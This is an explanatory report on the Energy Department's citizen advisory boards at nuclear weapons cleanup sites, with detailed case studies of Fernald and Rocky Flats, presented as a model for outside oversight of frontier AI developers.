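# Citizen advisory boards as a check on frontier AI development

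## What the Energy Department's citizen boards are

A citizen advisory board is a group of people, most of them laypeople, who meet regularly to advise an organisation whose decisions affect them. Since the early 1990s the US Department of Energy has kept such boards at places where it and its predecessors made nuclear weapons. The department's site-specific advisory boards, or site boards for short, are standing groups of local citizens, each advising on the cleanup of one nuclear site. Eight exist today: at Hanford in Washington State, Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, and in Idaho, Nevada and northern New Mexico, where the site is Los Alamos. They report to the department's Office of Environmental Management, which runs the cleanup, and have no power to make decisions.

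The boards' history is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies regularly have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release or to keep training. They gain from going ahead, and outsiders can rarely check their judgement because it is technical and the companies hold most of the evidence. People living around the weapons sites were in much the same position towards the Energy Department for forty years. The two situations differ in some ways (hazardous waste law is decades older than any law on frontier AI), but there are probably few other cases in which laypeople have advised on decisions of this sort for three decades and left minutes.

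### What the weapons sites left behind

The United States built its nuclear arsenal in a network of reactors, chemical plants, laboratories and assembly works. Jennifer Weeks, in *Advice*, a Harvard paper from about 2000 on the site boards, counted sixteen major sites at the network's peak and many smaller ones. The sites' operators spilled liquid high-level radioactive waste into soil and groundwater, buried radioactive and toxic waste in shallow trenches, and discharged mercury and other hazardous materials into rivers and streams. At many sites the pollution spread beyond the boundary. Weeks put the contaminated water, most of it underground, at 1.8 billion cubic metres and the contaminated soil and other solids at 79 million. She also counted about 5,100 surplus buildings and other facilities.

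Cleaning up this waste will take longer than producing it did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) that work was still going on at 15 sites in May 2025. The Office of Environmental Management expected the remaining work to cost more than half a trillion dollars and possibly last until 2122. Nuclear Engineering International, using GAO's figures, reported that about 40 million cubic metres of contaminated soil and debris remain at 12 of the sites.

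The department had also hidden much of the damage. Production was secret for national security reasons, and site managers used the secrecy to evade federal environmental law. No outside agency licensed or inspected the production plants, and the department judged its contractors mainly on whether they met production targets. For years the department assured neighbours that the sites were safe. In the 1980s, many communities learned that they had been drinking contaminated water or living with radioactive air emissions and toxic spills.

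The department signed cleanup agreements with states and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but these did not restore trust. Weeks notes that officials later admitted they had knowingly promised schedules they could not keep, to maintain weapons production and avoid prosecution. Residents in 1990 had good reason, given this record, to disbelieve the department. They also had little chance to question it. The main channels were public hearings and comment periods, which tended to come late, and critics called the department's environmental impact statements "post hoc rationalizations of decisions already made".

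### Who decides on a cleanup

The Energy Department owns the sites, is responsible for the contamination and pays for the cleanup with money that Congress appropriates each year. Its Office of Environmental Management had about $8.5 billion in fiscal year 2025. The department also partly regulates itself, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 generally authorises it to regulate defence nuclear facilities and radioactive waste.

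Private contractors carry out much of the cleanup and often plan it too. During the production years, the department and its predecessors shielded contractors from legal claims for environmental damage and sometimes paid them bonuses worth millions of dollars. The contractors therefore had little to lose from handling waste badly.

The department's outside regulators are EPA and the state agencies that can legally enforce cleanup terms on it. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 covers hazardous waste, including the hazardous part of waste that is also radioactive. EPA can authorise a state to run its own programme in place of the federal one, and GAO notes that many cleanup sites operate under permits that states issue and enforce. At many sites, the department and the regulators have also negotiated a cleanup agreement with dated milestones. The department has to ask the regulators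 to change a date, and if they refuse, it can take the matter to dispute resolution.

A site board is outside this chain of authority and cannot fine anyone, delay a permit or withhold money. It influences decisions only when someone with legal power takes its advice or fears the trouble that would follow from ignoring it.

### The Keystone dialogue

The idea for the boards came out of a dispute over cleanup funding. In 1989 a House subcommittee examined how the Energy Department set its cleanup priorities, and the governors of ten states wrote to the Secretary of Energy to demand a national programme. Congress was also debating a bill to let states fine federal agencies that broke hazardous-waste law. The agencies feared fines for missing deadlines that Congress had not given them the money to meet, and they wanted an agreed way of deciding which work should wait. Late in 1990 EPA asked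 the Keystone Center, a Colorado non-profit that manages environmental conflicts, to bring the parties together.

They first met in June 1991. They meant only to exchange views, but by October they had decided to seek recommendations everyone could accept. In 1992 the group became an official body under EPA, the Federal Facilities Environmental Restoration Dialogue Committee. Its members came from federal agencies, states, tribes, local governments, unions and environmental and community groups, and took part as individuals. The committee published an interim report in February 1993 and a final one in April 1996. It considered a point agreed only if no member dissented. Its recommendations on advisory boards are rather striking because officials from the polluting agencies had signed them.

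The Federal Facilities Environmental Restoration Dialogue Committee (1996) recommended that agencies set up a board wherever a government body requested it or fifty residents signed a petition. It said members should mainly be people directly affected by the cleanup, and critics of the site should be eligible. Contractor employees with decision-making jobs should not serve. The most senior official available should attend meetings in person, since experience had shown that citizens stop taking part when managers stay away or dismiss their advice without explanation.

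The 1993 interim report had been more specific about how to select members. Regulators would gather nominations and draw up the list of members. The polluting agency would have to accept the list unless it lacked diversity or balance, and would have to explain any rejection publicly. By 1996 the committee had seen communities succeed with other methods, so it asked only for an open and fair process.

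The committee also recommended a duty to respond, which requires the body that receives advice to answer it in writing, with reasons. It wanted agencies to report which recommendations they would carry out, which needed changes and which they rejected and why, and it let boards ask for the answer in writing. It also recommended money for independent technical review, meaning analysis by experts whom the citizens, not the overseen organisation, choose or direct. A board with a clear need could hire a consultant to review the agency's documents, but it could not use the money for its own sampling or to support a lawsuit.

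The Energy Department's first site board was a citizens' task force set up in 1993 at Fernald, a former uranium plant near Cincinnati. By December 1995 there were eleven boards, and Paducah became the twelfth in 1996. In January of that year, the Department of Energy and EPA's *Site-Specific Advisory Board Final Guidance* (1996) adopted much of what the committee had asked for. The department had to tell a board which parts of its advice it had not accepted and why, and local offices were to budget for independent technical review. Five of the twelve boards have since closed (Fernald, Monticello, Pantex, Rocky Flats and Sandia) and Portsmouth has joined, leaving eight today. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board Policies Desk Reference* (2022) attributes the closures to a finished cleanup, a fulfilled mission or a board's "diminished effectiveness",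 but does not specify which reason applied to which board.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 normally applies when a federal agency sets up a group of outsiders to advise it. Congress passed the Act because many existing committees seemed useless, while others seemed so powerful and so open to special interests that critics spoke of a fifth arm of government. There were somewhere between 1,500 and 3,000 committees at the time, and none had to register. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act and Public Participation in Environmental Policy* (Long and Beierle, 1999) describes the Act's requirements. An advisory committee needs a written charter that explains its mission and a membership balanced in viewpoint. It must announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public where possible, keep minutes and let people see the papers it works from.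 It ends after two years unless the agency renews the charter or a statute provides otherwise.

The Act also gives the agency control over meetings. A federal official must attend each one, approves the agenda and can adjourn the session. The current text, the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), makes such committees "advisory only" and leaves the decision on every matter they consider to the responsible official. When a committee that advises the President publishes a report, the President must tell Congress within a year what action will follow, or why none will. A department that receives advice from its own committee has no equivalent duty under the Act.

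Long and Beierle concluded that the Act had provided cheap, reasonably unbiased advice in the open, as its drafters wanted. They also thought it discouraged participation, because forming a committee takes so much procedure that local groups seldom manage it, and officials who fear lawsuits avoid consulting people outside the Act. They called the resulting committees "top down". The Keystone committee also had doubts. In 1993 it advised against chartering every board under the Act, and in its final report it warned that some communities thought agencies could abuse their powers over agendas and adjournment. The Defense Department left its boards at military bases unchartered, while the Energy Department chartered its site boards, which gave them a legal right to openness and put them under the control of the agency they advise. The Act would not apply to a board that advises a private company,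 since it covers only advice to the President and federal agencies.

### The charter of 2026

The local site boards are legally chapters of a single board, which has one national charter. The current version, the Department of Energy's *Advisory Board Charter*, was filed with Congress on 31 March 2026 and has thirteen short clauses.

The charter describes the boards' duties in a single sentence, as "solely advisory in nature". Boards may advise on a broad range of subjects (cleanup, waste, surplus buildings, future land use, communications and budget priorities), but "at the request of" the Assistant Secretary, the political appointee who heads the Office of Environmental Management, or of the managers at each site. The charter does not forbid a board to volunteer advice, and the same phrase appears in the department's 2022 rulebook. Still, the wording gives a manager who would rather not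 hear about a subject a reason not to ask. The department also decides when local boards meet, monthly or less often, "depending on the needs of the Department".

The boards have about 160 members, or about twenty each. The 1994 charter allowed for 400, assuming 15 to 30 members at every site then under consideration, so much of the difference comes from having fewer sites. Members serve two-year terms for up to six years in total, or longer if a site manager has searched thoroughly for a replacement and found nobody. Most members must live or work in counties near the cleanup, but none need expertise. Site workers and union members may join if their employer or union does not pay them to serve.

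The Assistant Secretary appoints the members and can remove them, and the charter sets no grounds for removal, whereas under the 1993 scheme regulators would have drawn up the list. The department has recently used its control over membership. The Exchange Monitor's *DOE plans to shrink Hanford board; state blasts move* reported an August 2026 plan to cut the Hanford board to 20 members and bring appointments there under the federal government.

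Other governments have a weaker position on the boards than they once had. The 1994 charter listed local governments and Indian tribes as possible board members and gave EPA and the states *ex officio* seats. Under the 2026 text, the department may invite federal, state, local and tribal governments to name liaisons, who can join the discussion but cannot vote, hold office or count towards a quorum. Even a tribe with treaty rights in the land around a site therefore has no vote as a government.

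The boards cost about $2.9 million a year, roughly 0.03 per cent of the cleanup budget. Of this, $563,000 pays for four federal employees, $2.27 million covers other internal costs, including meetings, federal travel and contractors, and about $89,000 goes to reimbursements such as members' travel. Members are unpaid. In 1996 the department allowed a modest daily wage for people who could not otherwise afford to serve and whose absence would unbalance a board. The 2026 charter has no such exception. Unpaid service over several years suits retired people and those with flexible jobs, which makes it harder to achieve the balance the Act requires.

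The charter expires at the end of March 2028, two years after filing, and the boards cannot meet after that unless the department renews it. The department has renewed the site boards' charter every two years since 1996, but it let a separate national board of cleanup experts lapse after thirty years, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Administration not renewing nuclear cleanup advisory board*. The site boards' charter could lapse too.

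The charter neither requires the Department of Energy to respond to recommendations nor provides for independent technical review. Weaker versions of both exist as departmental policy. On its website, the department lists among its obligations a timely response to all recommendations and adequate funding for "administrative and technical support", and the 2022 rulebook sets local offices a target of replying within 90 days. These promises are useful, but the department wrote them and can withdraw them, and support that it supplies may not be independent.

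### Capture, and four questions for any board

An oversight body is captured when it serves the interests of the organisation it is supposed to watch. Congress had this danger in mind when it passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. The Act requires that a committee's advice not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest", but it leaves the appointing authority in charge of appointments.

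A board can be captured without pressure from above. Many towns near the weapons sites depend on them economically, so local officials have good reason to help a site keep its contracts and win new work. Weeks reported that some observers thought boards at sites still doing weapons work had been taken over by advocates who used them to stay on good terms with the department. Board members replied that they gave the department tough advice, although some conceded that they looked too supportive. Such a dispute is hard to settle from the outside, because a board that agrees with the department may be captured or may have looked into the matter and found that the department was right.

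Four questions help to tell these apart, whether the body is a site board, a council that watches an oil company or a panel that an AI company has convened. The first is who sits on it. Some members hold an organisational seat and speak for a named group, such as a tribe, union, city or environmental organisation. Others hold an at-large seat and speak only for themselves. A group can replace its own delegate and can protest if the board shuts that person out, whereas an at-large member who falls out with the agency usually has no group to support them.

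A board that hears only the agency's briefings can catch contradictions in them, but it will struggle to notice what they leave out. So the money for independent technical review matters, as do early access to documents and time to read them.

Formal advice is a written recommendation that the whole board adopts and sends to the agency. It is easy to count, but by itself it is weak evidence that the board changes anything, because an agency can accept advice to do what it had already planned. Better evidence is a decision that changed after the board spoke, with no other obvious cause, and preferably in a way that was burdensome or inconvenient for the agency. Such evidence is scarcer than it should be because, around 2000, the department was not tracking what happened to recommendations across its sites.

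The Energy Department controls the site boards. Under the Act and the 2026 charter, it appoints and removes their members, approves their agendas, pays their bills and can close them down.

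## Fernald: a board that helped decide where the waste would go

The Energy Department has credited its first site board, at Fernald in Ohio, with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion, and later accounts put the figure close to $3 billion. If that is right, Fernald is strong evidence that laypeople can improve a technical decision. But the size of the saving depends on what the department would have done without the board.

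### A uranium plant above an aquifer

From 1952 to 1989 the Fernald plant, about 18 miles north-west of Cincinnati, turned uranium ore into pure metal for nuclear weapons. It stood in farming country above the Great Miami Aquifer, the region's main source of drinking water. Participedia's case study *Fernald Citizens Advisory Board (FCAB)* (2010) estimates that over a million pounds of uranium escaped. *Technical Approach to Finalizing Sensible Soil Cleanup Levels* (Carr, Jewett and colleagues, 1996) reported more than 8,000 parts per million of uranium in the soil at the plant's scrap metal pile. Soil just outside the fence had about 20 parts per million, five times the natural level. Fainter traces covered up to 11 square miles.

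In 1984 the plant reported that a dust collector had released some 200 pounds of uranium, and Lisa Crawford, who lived nearby, learned that her family's well was contaminated. *Fernald —As Closure Approaches* (Wagner, 2006) describes how Crawford and her neighbours formed Fernald Residents for Environmental Safety and Health (FRESH) and made themselves experts on radiological contamination. Residents sued the plant's operator in January 1985 and settled in 1989 for $78 million, according to the University of Cincinnati. Ohio also sued the department. Production stopped in 1989, and EPA put Fernald on its Superfund list of the country's worst hazardous-waste sites. By the time the department's managers began the cleanup, the neighbours were organised, well informed and willing to go to court.

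### Seventeen members and four questions

In August 1993 the department and its regulators, EPA and Ohio EPA, set up the Fernald Citizens Task Force, which became the Fernald Citizens Advisory Board in 1997. The department hired Eula Bingham, a professor of environmental health who had run the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, to propose the first members and a chair and to draft a charter. It accepted all her recommendations, and she then had no further role.

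Bingham chose John Applegate, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, as chair. Applegate describes the task force in detail in *Beyond the Usual Suspects* (1998) and warns that personal experience brings bias. The seventeen original members included neighbours, environmentalists, township and county officials, union leaders, businesspeople, health professionals and educators. About equal numbers had a high-school education, a college degree and a professional degree, though Applegate concedes the group was less ethnically diverse than it should have been. One rejected candidate got a seat by applying to the task force directly and arguing that it lacked an important point of view.

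Many members came from organisations, but all spoke only for themselves, so in practice they held at-large seats. Applegate thought people deliberate more freely when they cannot bind their group. The senior site officials of the department, EPA and Ohio EPA also sat on the task force but could not vote.

Under its charter, the board was to answer four questions: what the land should be used for after the cleanup, how much risk could remain, where the waste should go and which work should come first. Its answers would amount to a plan for the whole site.

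### Getting to grips with three million cubic yards

The site held over 3 million cubic yards (2.3 million cubic metres) of waste and contaminated material. The department had split the problem into five "operable units": the waste pits, other waste areas, the production buildings, the storage silos, and the soil and groundwater. Each unit had its own studies and legal decision. This was convenient for administrators but discouraged people from considering the site as a whole, even though some choices, such as building a disposal facility on the property, would affect nearly every unit.

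The task force first agreed on a general strategy and then hired Douglas Sarno's firm, Phoenix Environmental, as its technical consultant. The Fernald Citizens Advisory Board's *Draft Minutes, September 11, 1999* (1999) still list Sarno among the support staff six years later. The consultant was independent of the site, but *Risk and the New Rules of Decisionmaking* (Sarno, 1994) mentions Sarno's work for both EPA and the Energy Department. Support and administration cost the department about $250,000 a year.

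Applegate wanted members to be treated like senior executives, who need reliable summaries, detail when they ask for it and proper answers, but not every measurement. The members started with conditions at the site, the available remedies and the idea of environmental risk, then went on to health effects, uncertainties and costs. The site's technical staff attended when the group discussed their data. When these staff discovered that they had reported wrong figures for soil contamination, they explained how they had collected the data and how the error arose, and Applegate says the members respected their candour. Although the group had its own interpreter, it still relied on the site for the underlying measurements.

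### FutureSite

The four questions were hard to answer separately. Risk is exposure multiplied by toxicity, so the amount of a contaminant that can safely stay in the ground depends on who will use the land. In an example from Sarno, quoted by Applegate, the same remaining risk might require cleaning soil to 5 parts per million where people will live but only to 20 on an industrial site. Carr and colleagues found that slightly stricter cleanup levels at Fernald meant digging up much more soil, at much greater cost. The choice of cleanup level therefore also affected how much soil needed a disposal site.

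In *Futuresite*, Applegate and Sarno (1997) presented a game they had built to explain the contamination, the health hazards and the possible uses of the land to laypeople. It was also meant to get board members used to cooperating before they made real plans. Rubiati (2003), in *The Role of Citizen Participation in Decision-Making for Environmental Planning*, describes its core as a model of soil volumes. Each future use required the removal of soil contaminated above certain concentrations, and the total was the sum of what would stay on site and what would leave. A player who wanted farmland had to account for more digging, a higher cost and more soil for Fernald or some other community to accept.

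The site's engineers worked through a similar set of trade-offs for the legal record. They compared four options, which they drew up with the task force's discussions in mind:

1. Clean the whole property well enough for a family farm anywhere on it.
2. Gather contaminated soil in one area and make the rest fit for farming.
3. Gather contaminated soil in one area and limit the rest to recreation, business or open space.
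4. Keep the entire property closed for waste management, and clean it only enough to protect a trespasser.

### The balanced approach

The task force issued an interim report on land use and remaining risk in November 1994 and its full report in July 1995. It ruled out homes and farms on the site, which put it close to the third option. It wanted the aquifer restored and the soil cleaned enough to protect the aquifer from further contamination. It did not ask for a return to natural conditions. That would have meant stripping the surface soil for five miles around, according to *Fernald's Approved Ten Year Plan Lessons Learned and Future Challenges*, an early 1997 paper by Carr, Hagen and Reising, two of them managers at the cleanup contractor and one at the department. The task force left the choice of specific uses to "people of surrounding townships, and local planning and zoning officials",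 as quoted in the Fernald Community Reuse Organization's *1999-2002 Community Transition Plan* (1998).

Waste disposal was the most divisive question. Burying everything on site was cheapest and simplest, but residents instinctively wanted to send it all away. The most hazardous material was several orders of magnitude more radioactive than the rest, and there was far less of it. The task force therefore recommended shipping that material off site and putting the lightly contaminated soil and debris in an engineered cell on the property, which would take waste only from Fernald. Members called this the balanced approach. According to Participedia, the split was 80 per cent on site and 20 per cent off site.

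They had also considered how shipping would affect communities along the routes and near the disposal sites. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Stewardship of DOE Legacy Waste Sites* (2003), written by a committee that had visited Fernald, reports that local people saw keeping some waste as sharing the burden.

The board voted 13 to 1 for an on-site cell. The report set out the dissenter's case in full, and every member agreed on the conditions such a cell would have to meet.

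### From advice to legal decisions

A Superfund cleanup becomes binding through a record of decision, and Fernald's five units each received one between 1993 and 1996. In a record that called for sending waste off site, EPA noted that the agencies would later review the cleanup levels in light of the task force's advice on land use. The record for soil and groundwater, which followed the task force's final report, set cleanup levels for the whole site and provided for disposing of contaminated soil on the property. The soil levels limited the added cancer risk to one in a million for a person using undeveloped parkland on the site and one in 100,000 for a farmer living outside it. The department and both regulators accepted the task force's recommendations.

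The dates make it harder to say who influenced whom. EPA (1995) records a decision on 8 June 1995, a month before the task force's full report, to build an on-site cell for waste from the second unit. Carr and colleagues (1997) write that the task force "concurred with" existing decisions to ship the worst waste away. So both halves of the balanced approach were at least partly official policy before the task force formally proposed it. But agency officials had been attending its meetings for nearly two years and knew what the members were likely to recommend.

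### How much did the board save?

The estimate of more than $2 billion in savings came from the department itself. Carol Henry, a senior official there, told a presidential and congressional commission that the saving was relative to "the cost of the department's original plans". Carr and colleagues attributed $1.3 billion to the recommended cleanup levels and $850 million to the on-site cell, for a total of $2.15 billion.

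The $3 billion figure was originally the saving from a faster cleanup. The same paper gives it as the difference between a 25-year cleanup costing $5.8 billion and a ten-year plan costing about $2.8 billion. Much of that saving came from finishing early, which reduced spending on overheads and on maintaining buildings due for demolition. The Fernald Community Reuse Organization also credited the $3 billion to the accelerated plan. By 2006 Wagner, who worked for the contractor, was crediting "nearly $3 billion" to the balanced approach alone, which seems to confuse that approach with the accelerated plan. The task force deserves some of the credit because it had recommended a faster cleanup and its other advice fed into the ten-year plan, but the department and the contractor drew up the plan. Participedia uses a different baseline, $7.2 billion, and puts the saving from the cell at $700 million.

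The $2.15 billion is therefore the better estimate of what the board's advice was worth, but it is still uncertain. It came from the organisations running the cleanup, which had an interest in reporting a success. The only stricter standard the 1997 paper describes is a return to natural conditions. If the $1.3 billion was measured against that standard, much of the saving is hypothetical, since Congress would probably never have paid for such a cleanup.

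On technical grounds, the regulators might well have reached the same result without the board. The cell was cheaper than shipping, they had already chosen one for the second unit, and the engineers knew how quickly costs rose with stricter levels. It is less clear that they could have carried it out, because residents who already had a $78 million settlement could have fought a radioactive waste facility next to their homes for years. Henry said public involvement let the department make decisions "it could never make unilaterally", and this seems the more plausible account of what the board contributed.

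Fernald is weaker evidence that a board can push an agency to do something it does not want to do, because the board's main recommendation suited the department's budget. A smaller episode is better evidence. When the contractor was preparing to remove powdery waste from one of the silos, the board worried that people might inhale it and pressed for a chemical additive to make the powder clump. The contractor added that step.

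### How Applegate would build a board

Applegate drew general advice from this experience. A board should exist to advise on a decision, not to monitor an agency or act as its board of directors. It should start before the agency has a formal proposal and have at least several months to learn and deliberate. Senior officials should promise in writing to supply information on time, to leave room in the schedule for advice, and to explain in detail any departure from it, which is a fuller version of the duty to respond. These officials should join the board's discussions but not vote. A neutral chair is safer than one elected by members who barely know each other. Members should put off formal votes until they have explored every alternative, and all meetings should be open.

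Applegate also thought that people who regard cooperation as co-optation should attend as observers, not members. Leaving them off the board makes consensus easier, but it may exclude the critics most likely to notice capture. The risk was smaller at Fernald because FRESH remained a separate pressure group while some of its members, including Crawford, sat on the board.

### What the board regretted

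The board's review of its own work, the Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned From the Fernald Citizens Advisory Board Experience*, is mostly favourable but records some failures. Members regretted not communicating better with local governments, which were less engaged at Fernald than at other weapons sites. Township and county officials had sat on the original task force, but a few seats were evidently not enough to involve their governments. This mattered more because the board had left detailed land-use decisions to local people and officials.

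The board had also relied on allies at the department's headquarters. As those officials left, the board failed to build the same ties with their successors, and members believed their influence declined.

Unlike most site boards, Fernald's had no term limits. About three-quarters of the original members were still serving nearly ten years later. They knew the site extremely well, but Participedia suggests such a close-knit group could intimidate newcomers.

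### Conditions that helped

Production had ended before the task force met, so its advice could not interfere with making weapons. Local people still had money at stake, because the cleanup employed 2,464 people in 1997 and a faster cleanup would end those jobs sooner. The task force, which included union leaders, nevertheless backed a faster cleanup unanimously. This is some evidence that local economic interests had not captured it, although unanimous agreement might have been harder to reach at a plant that was expected to keep operating.

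The group also had a limited question to answer, about a site of about one square mile with an easily identifiable public. Its experience after 1995 suggests how much having a limited question mattered. *The Fernald Citizens Task Force*, a 1996 conference paper by people from the department, the university, the contractor and Sarno's firm, presents the board's move from shaping legal decisions to advising project managers as a success. But Participedia describes an awkward period of 18 to 24 months before the department realised that the board needed a specific task.

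Finally, the main decisions were still open. The exception in 1993 was how to treat the silo waste. The task force left that question alone because a decision was imminent and turning the waste into glass looked clearly best. Three years later the glass-making process ran into trouble and the department had to reconsider. The board now had time to study the alternatives, and it helped choose the replacement.

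## Rocky Flats: citizens win an independent review of the soil standard

The Fernald board's main advice saved the department money. But at Rocky Flats, a former plutonium plant 16 miles north-west of Denver, citizens wanted a stricter cleanup than the department had planned. They disputed the soil standard, a number that only specialists could calculate, so they asked for their own specialists.

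From 1952 to 1989 the plant shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons. Its largest release came from drums of contaminated oil stored outdoors. The oil leaked into the soil, which high winds spread eastwards. The FBI raided the plant in 1989 for evidence of environmental crimes. The site board began work in October 1993. According to the web history *Rocky Flats Citizens Advisory Board*, 83 people served on it before it closed in June 2006, including neighbours, plant workers, local officials, businesspeople and peace campaigners. They sent the agencies 117 recommendations, all by consensus. The board was a non-profit corporation funded entirely by a department grant, but it could hire its own experts. In 1997 it hired a contractor to review the site's environmental monitoring.

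### What a soil action level is

A soil action level is the concentration of a contaminant at which the people running a cleanup must act. At Rocky Flats that generally meant digging up the soil and shipping it away. For radioactive material, the level is measured in picocuries per gram. A picocurie is about 2.2 radioactive decays a minute, so a gram of soil at 651 picocuries undergoes about 24 decays a second, although it contains only about ten billionths of a gram of plutonium. Fallout from bomb tests has left about 0.04 picocuries per gram in ordinary soil along Colorado's Front Range.

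To calculate an action level, the agencies start from the largest yearly radiation dose they will accept, measured in millirem. They then estimate how many hours a future user of the land would spend there, how much dust that person would breathe in, how much soil they would swallow and whether they would eat food grown on the site. A computer model uses these estimates to calculate the yearly dose for each picocurie of radioactivity per gram of soil. The action level is the allowed dose divided by that figure, so halving the allowed dose halves the action level. The action level also falls if the agencies assume more dust in the air, because plutonium is most dangerous when people inhale it.

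### How the agencies arrived at 651

The Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council, a coalition led by state regulators, described the 1996 calculation in *Determining Cleanup Goals at Radioactively Contaminated Sites* (2002), a study of twelve sites. At a dose of 15 millirem a year, the model allowed 252 picocuries of plutonium per gram of soil for a resident, 1,088 for an office worker and 9,906 for someone using the land as open space, so the choice of user alone could change the limit about fortyfold.

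The agencies followed a draft EPA rule that limited the dose to 15 millirem for the expected user of the land and 85 millirem for a resident, in case the land restrictions failed and someone built a house there. They set the action level at whichever limit gave the lower concentration. In the open land around the plant, that was the resident limit, which gave 1,429 picocuries.

The better-known figure of 651 picocuries comes from the same standard. The soil also contains americium, which forms as some of the plutonium decays and had its own limit of 215 picocuries. Moore (1998), in *Migration of Plutonium in the Soil at Rocky Flats*, explains that the agencies' method allowed 651 picocuries of plutonium together with 117 of americium, because each contaminant uses up part of the allowed dose. The fractions of the two limits, 651/1,429 and 117/215, add up to one.

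### A review with one question left out

LeRoy Moore, of the Rocky Mountain Peace and Justice Center, was an original member of the site board and had campaigned against the plant since the 1970s. Much of the detailed record comes from him, a committed participant in the dispute.

In June 1995 a working group funded by the department recommended by consensus that the site be cleaned to background levels once technology and money allowed. The site board endorsed this, and in 1996 it asked the agencies to delay setting final soil levels. In October 1996 the department, EPA and Colorado's health department adopted the 651 standard as an interim level. By Moore's account, public opposition was almost unanimous. Several other contaminated sites had much lower levels, including 34 for part of Hanford and 40 for Enewetak Atoll, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs.

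Within a few months, campaigners, local governments and the site board called for an independent review of both the dose limits and the calculation. David Skaggs, a member of Congress, asked for a review of the calculation only, and the department eventually agreed to his request. Moore (2017), in *Plutonium and People Don't Mix*, gives much of the credit to chance. Al Alm, the assistant secretary in charge of the cleanup, was due to speak at a public meeting in Colorado just as the new level came out. Alm saw the audience's fury and told local officials to pay for a review.

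Excluding the dose limits seriously restricted the review. How much radiation a neighbour should have to accept is largely a question of values, on which laypeople have as good a claim to be heard as physicists. The citizens could challenge only the technical part of the standard, and they needed hired help to do it.

The Radionuclide Soil Action Level Oversight Panel formed in January 1998. Its members came from campaign groups, local governments and the general public, and some were technical specialists. They worked for about 18 months with a consultancy, the Risk Assessment Corporation (RAC). The department paid and the site board managed the contract. RAC compared cleanup levels at other sites, examined the available computer models and their inputs, made its own calculation and reviewed soil sampling methods. In February 2000, based on RAC's final report, the panel recommended lowering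 the plutonium level from 651 to 35.

### What moved the number

RAC built seven scenarios for the people who might use the land and looked for the one that required the strictest soil standard. It also considered how long fences and legal restrictions could be relied on. ITRC highlights two of RAC's changes to the calculation. First, RAC replaced single values for uncertain inputs with probability distributions, so that it could choose a soil level that would keep the dose within the limit in most plausible cases, not just the typical one. Second, it assumed much more dust in the air, because a prairie fire after the cleanup could strip the site's vegetation and expose the soil to wind.

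The dose limit probably mattered too, even though it was outside the review. According to Moore, Alm required the panel's level to limit any individual's dose to 15 millirem a year over the next 1,000 years. That removed the 85-millirem allowance for a resident. In the 1996 model, holding a resident to 15 millirem would by itself have cut the soil level from 651 to about 115. The rest of RAC's work, including the fire, would then account for the drop from 115 to 35. This division is rough and assumes that the 35, like the 651, allows for americium.

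RAC's website lists levels of 10 picocuries per gram for plutonium and 20 for uranium, and does not mention the 35 that Moore consistently gives as the panel's recommendation. Neither source explains the difference. An allowance for americium is unlikely to be the whole reason, since it lowered the plutonium figure by 54 per cent in 1996 and the drop from 35 to 10 is 71 per cent. The 10 may belong to a stricter scenario or a higher level of confidence. This report compares the agencies' decision with 35 because the panel asked them to adopt that figure.

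A separate study produced a third low number. The Rocky Mountain Peace and Justice Center asked the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a think tank near Washington, for a level not bound by Alm's condition. IEER's *Setting Cleanup Standards to Protect Future Generations* based its level on a future subsistence farmer living on the site and eating what grew there. According to Moore, it recommended 5 to 10 picocuries.

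### The level the agencies adopted

The agencies did not answer the panel directly. In the summer of 2000 they started a focus group on revising the cleanup agreement. The group met twice a month for about two years. Department officials and the regulators set its agenda, and unlike the site board, it could not adopt formal advice that the department had to answer. The agencies did not formally reject the figure of 35 until November 2002, when they published their own proposal, which they adopted in June 2003.

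| Standard | Plutonium (picocuries per gram) | Change from 651 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 agreement | 651 | – |
| Citizens' panel, 2000 | 35 | down 94.6% |
| Adopted 2003, top 3 feet | 50 | down 92.3% |
| Adopted 2003, 3 to 6 feet | 3,000 | up 361% |
| Adopted 2003, below 6 feet | no limit | – |

The figures for deeper soil come partly from GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006), an audit for two senators. Between three and six feet down, a reading of 3,000 would generally trigger digging, which had to continue until no soil above 1,000 remained. Moore reports that small patches could stay at 6,000 or 7,000, and that no limit applied below six feet. The 361 per cent figure depends on Moore's statement that the 1996 level applied at every depth, but ITRC lists it as a level for surface soil.

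There is a good case that the review forced a large change. The surface level fell by 92 per cent, from 651 to 50, which was much closer to the panel's 35. The agencies' new calculation also used probability distributions and allowed for fires, as RAC's had. But these methods did not produce the 50. Congress had decided in December 2001 that the site would become a wildlife refuge, so the agencies now assumed that its main user would be a refuge worker. ITRC's preliminary 2002 figures for that worker were 1,150 picocuries of plutonium at an added cancer risk of one in 10,000, the highest risk EPA normally accepts, and 115 at one in 100,000.

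Colorado officials told GAO that the agencies first chose a risk of one in 100,000 for every contaminant, which for plutonium meant about 116 picocuries, and then went down to 50 after working with community groups. That 57 per cent cut is therefore the part of the change most clearly due to the citizens. They may deserve credit for more of it, because the agencies would have had less reason to abandon 651 picocuries without the review. GAO estimates the risk at 50 picocuries to be one in 500,000. Simple scaling from the 116 figure gives about one in 230,000, which is still within EPA's range.

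Moore (2005), in *The bait-and-switch cleanup*, takes a much less favourable view, describing the stricter surface rule as a trade for the looser rule for deeper soil. The department and its cleanup contractor, Kaiser-Hill, had agreed with Congress on a closing date and a fixed total of about $7 billion, of which $473 million was for soil and water. The new standard cost no more than the old one. The focus group had met for about a year before a department official revealed the spending limit, which the official later compared to "throwing a dead rat on the table". When the agencies asked for comments on their proposal, 86 per cent of those who replied rejected it.

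The agencies justified the trade by pointing out that plutonium at Rocky Flats hardly dissolves and that people are much less likely to inhale it from several feet down. Moore objects that plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, during which animals or people will probably dig there. A state official told campaigners in 2001 that the agencies were looking only 100 to 150 years ahead.

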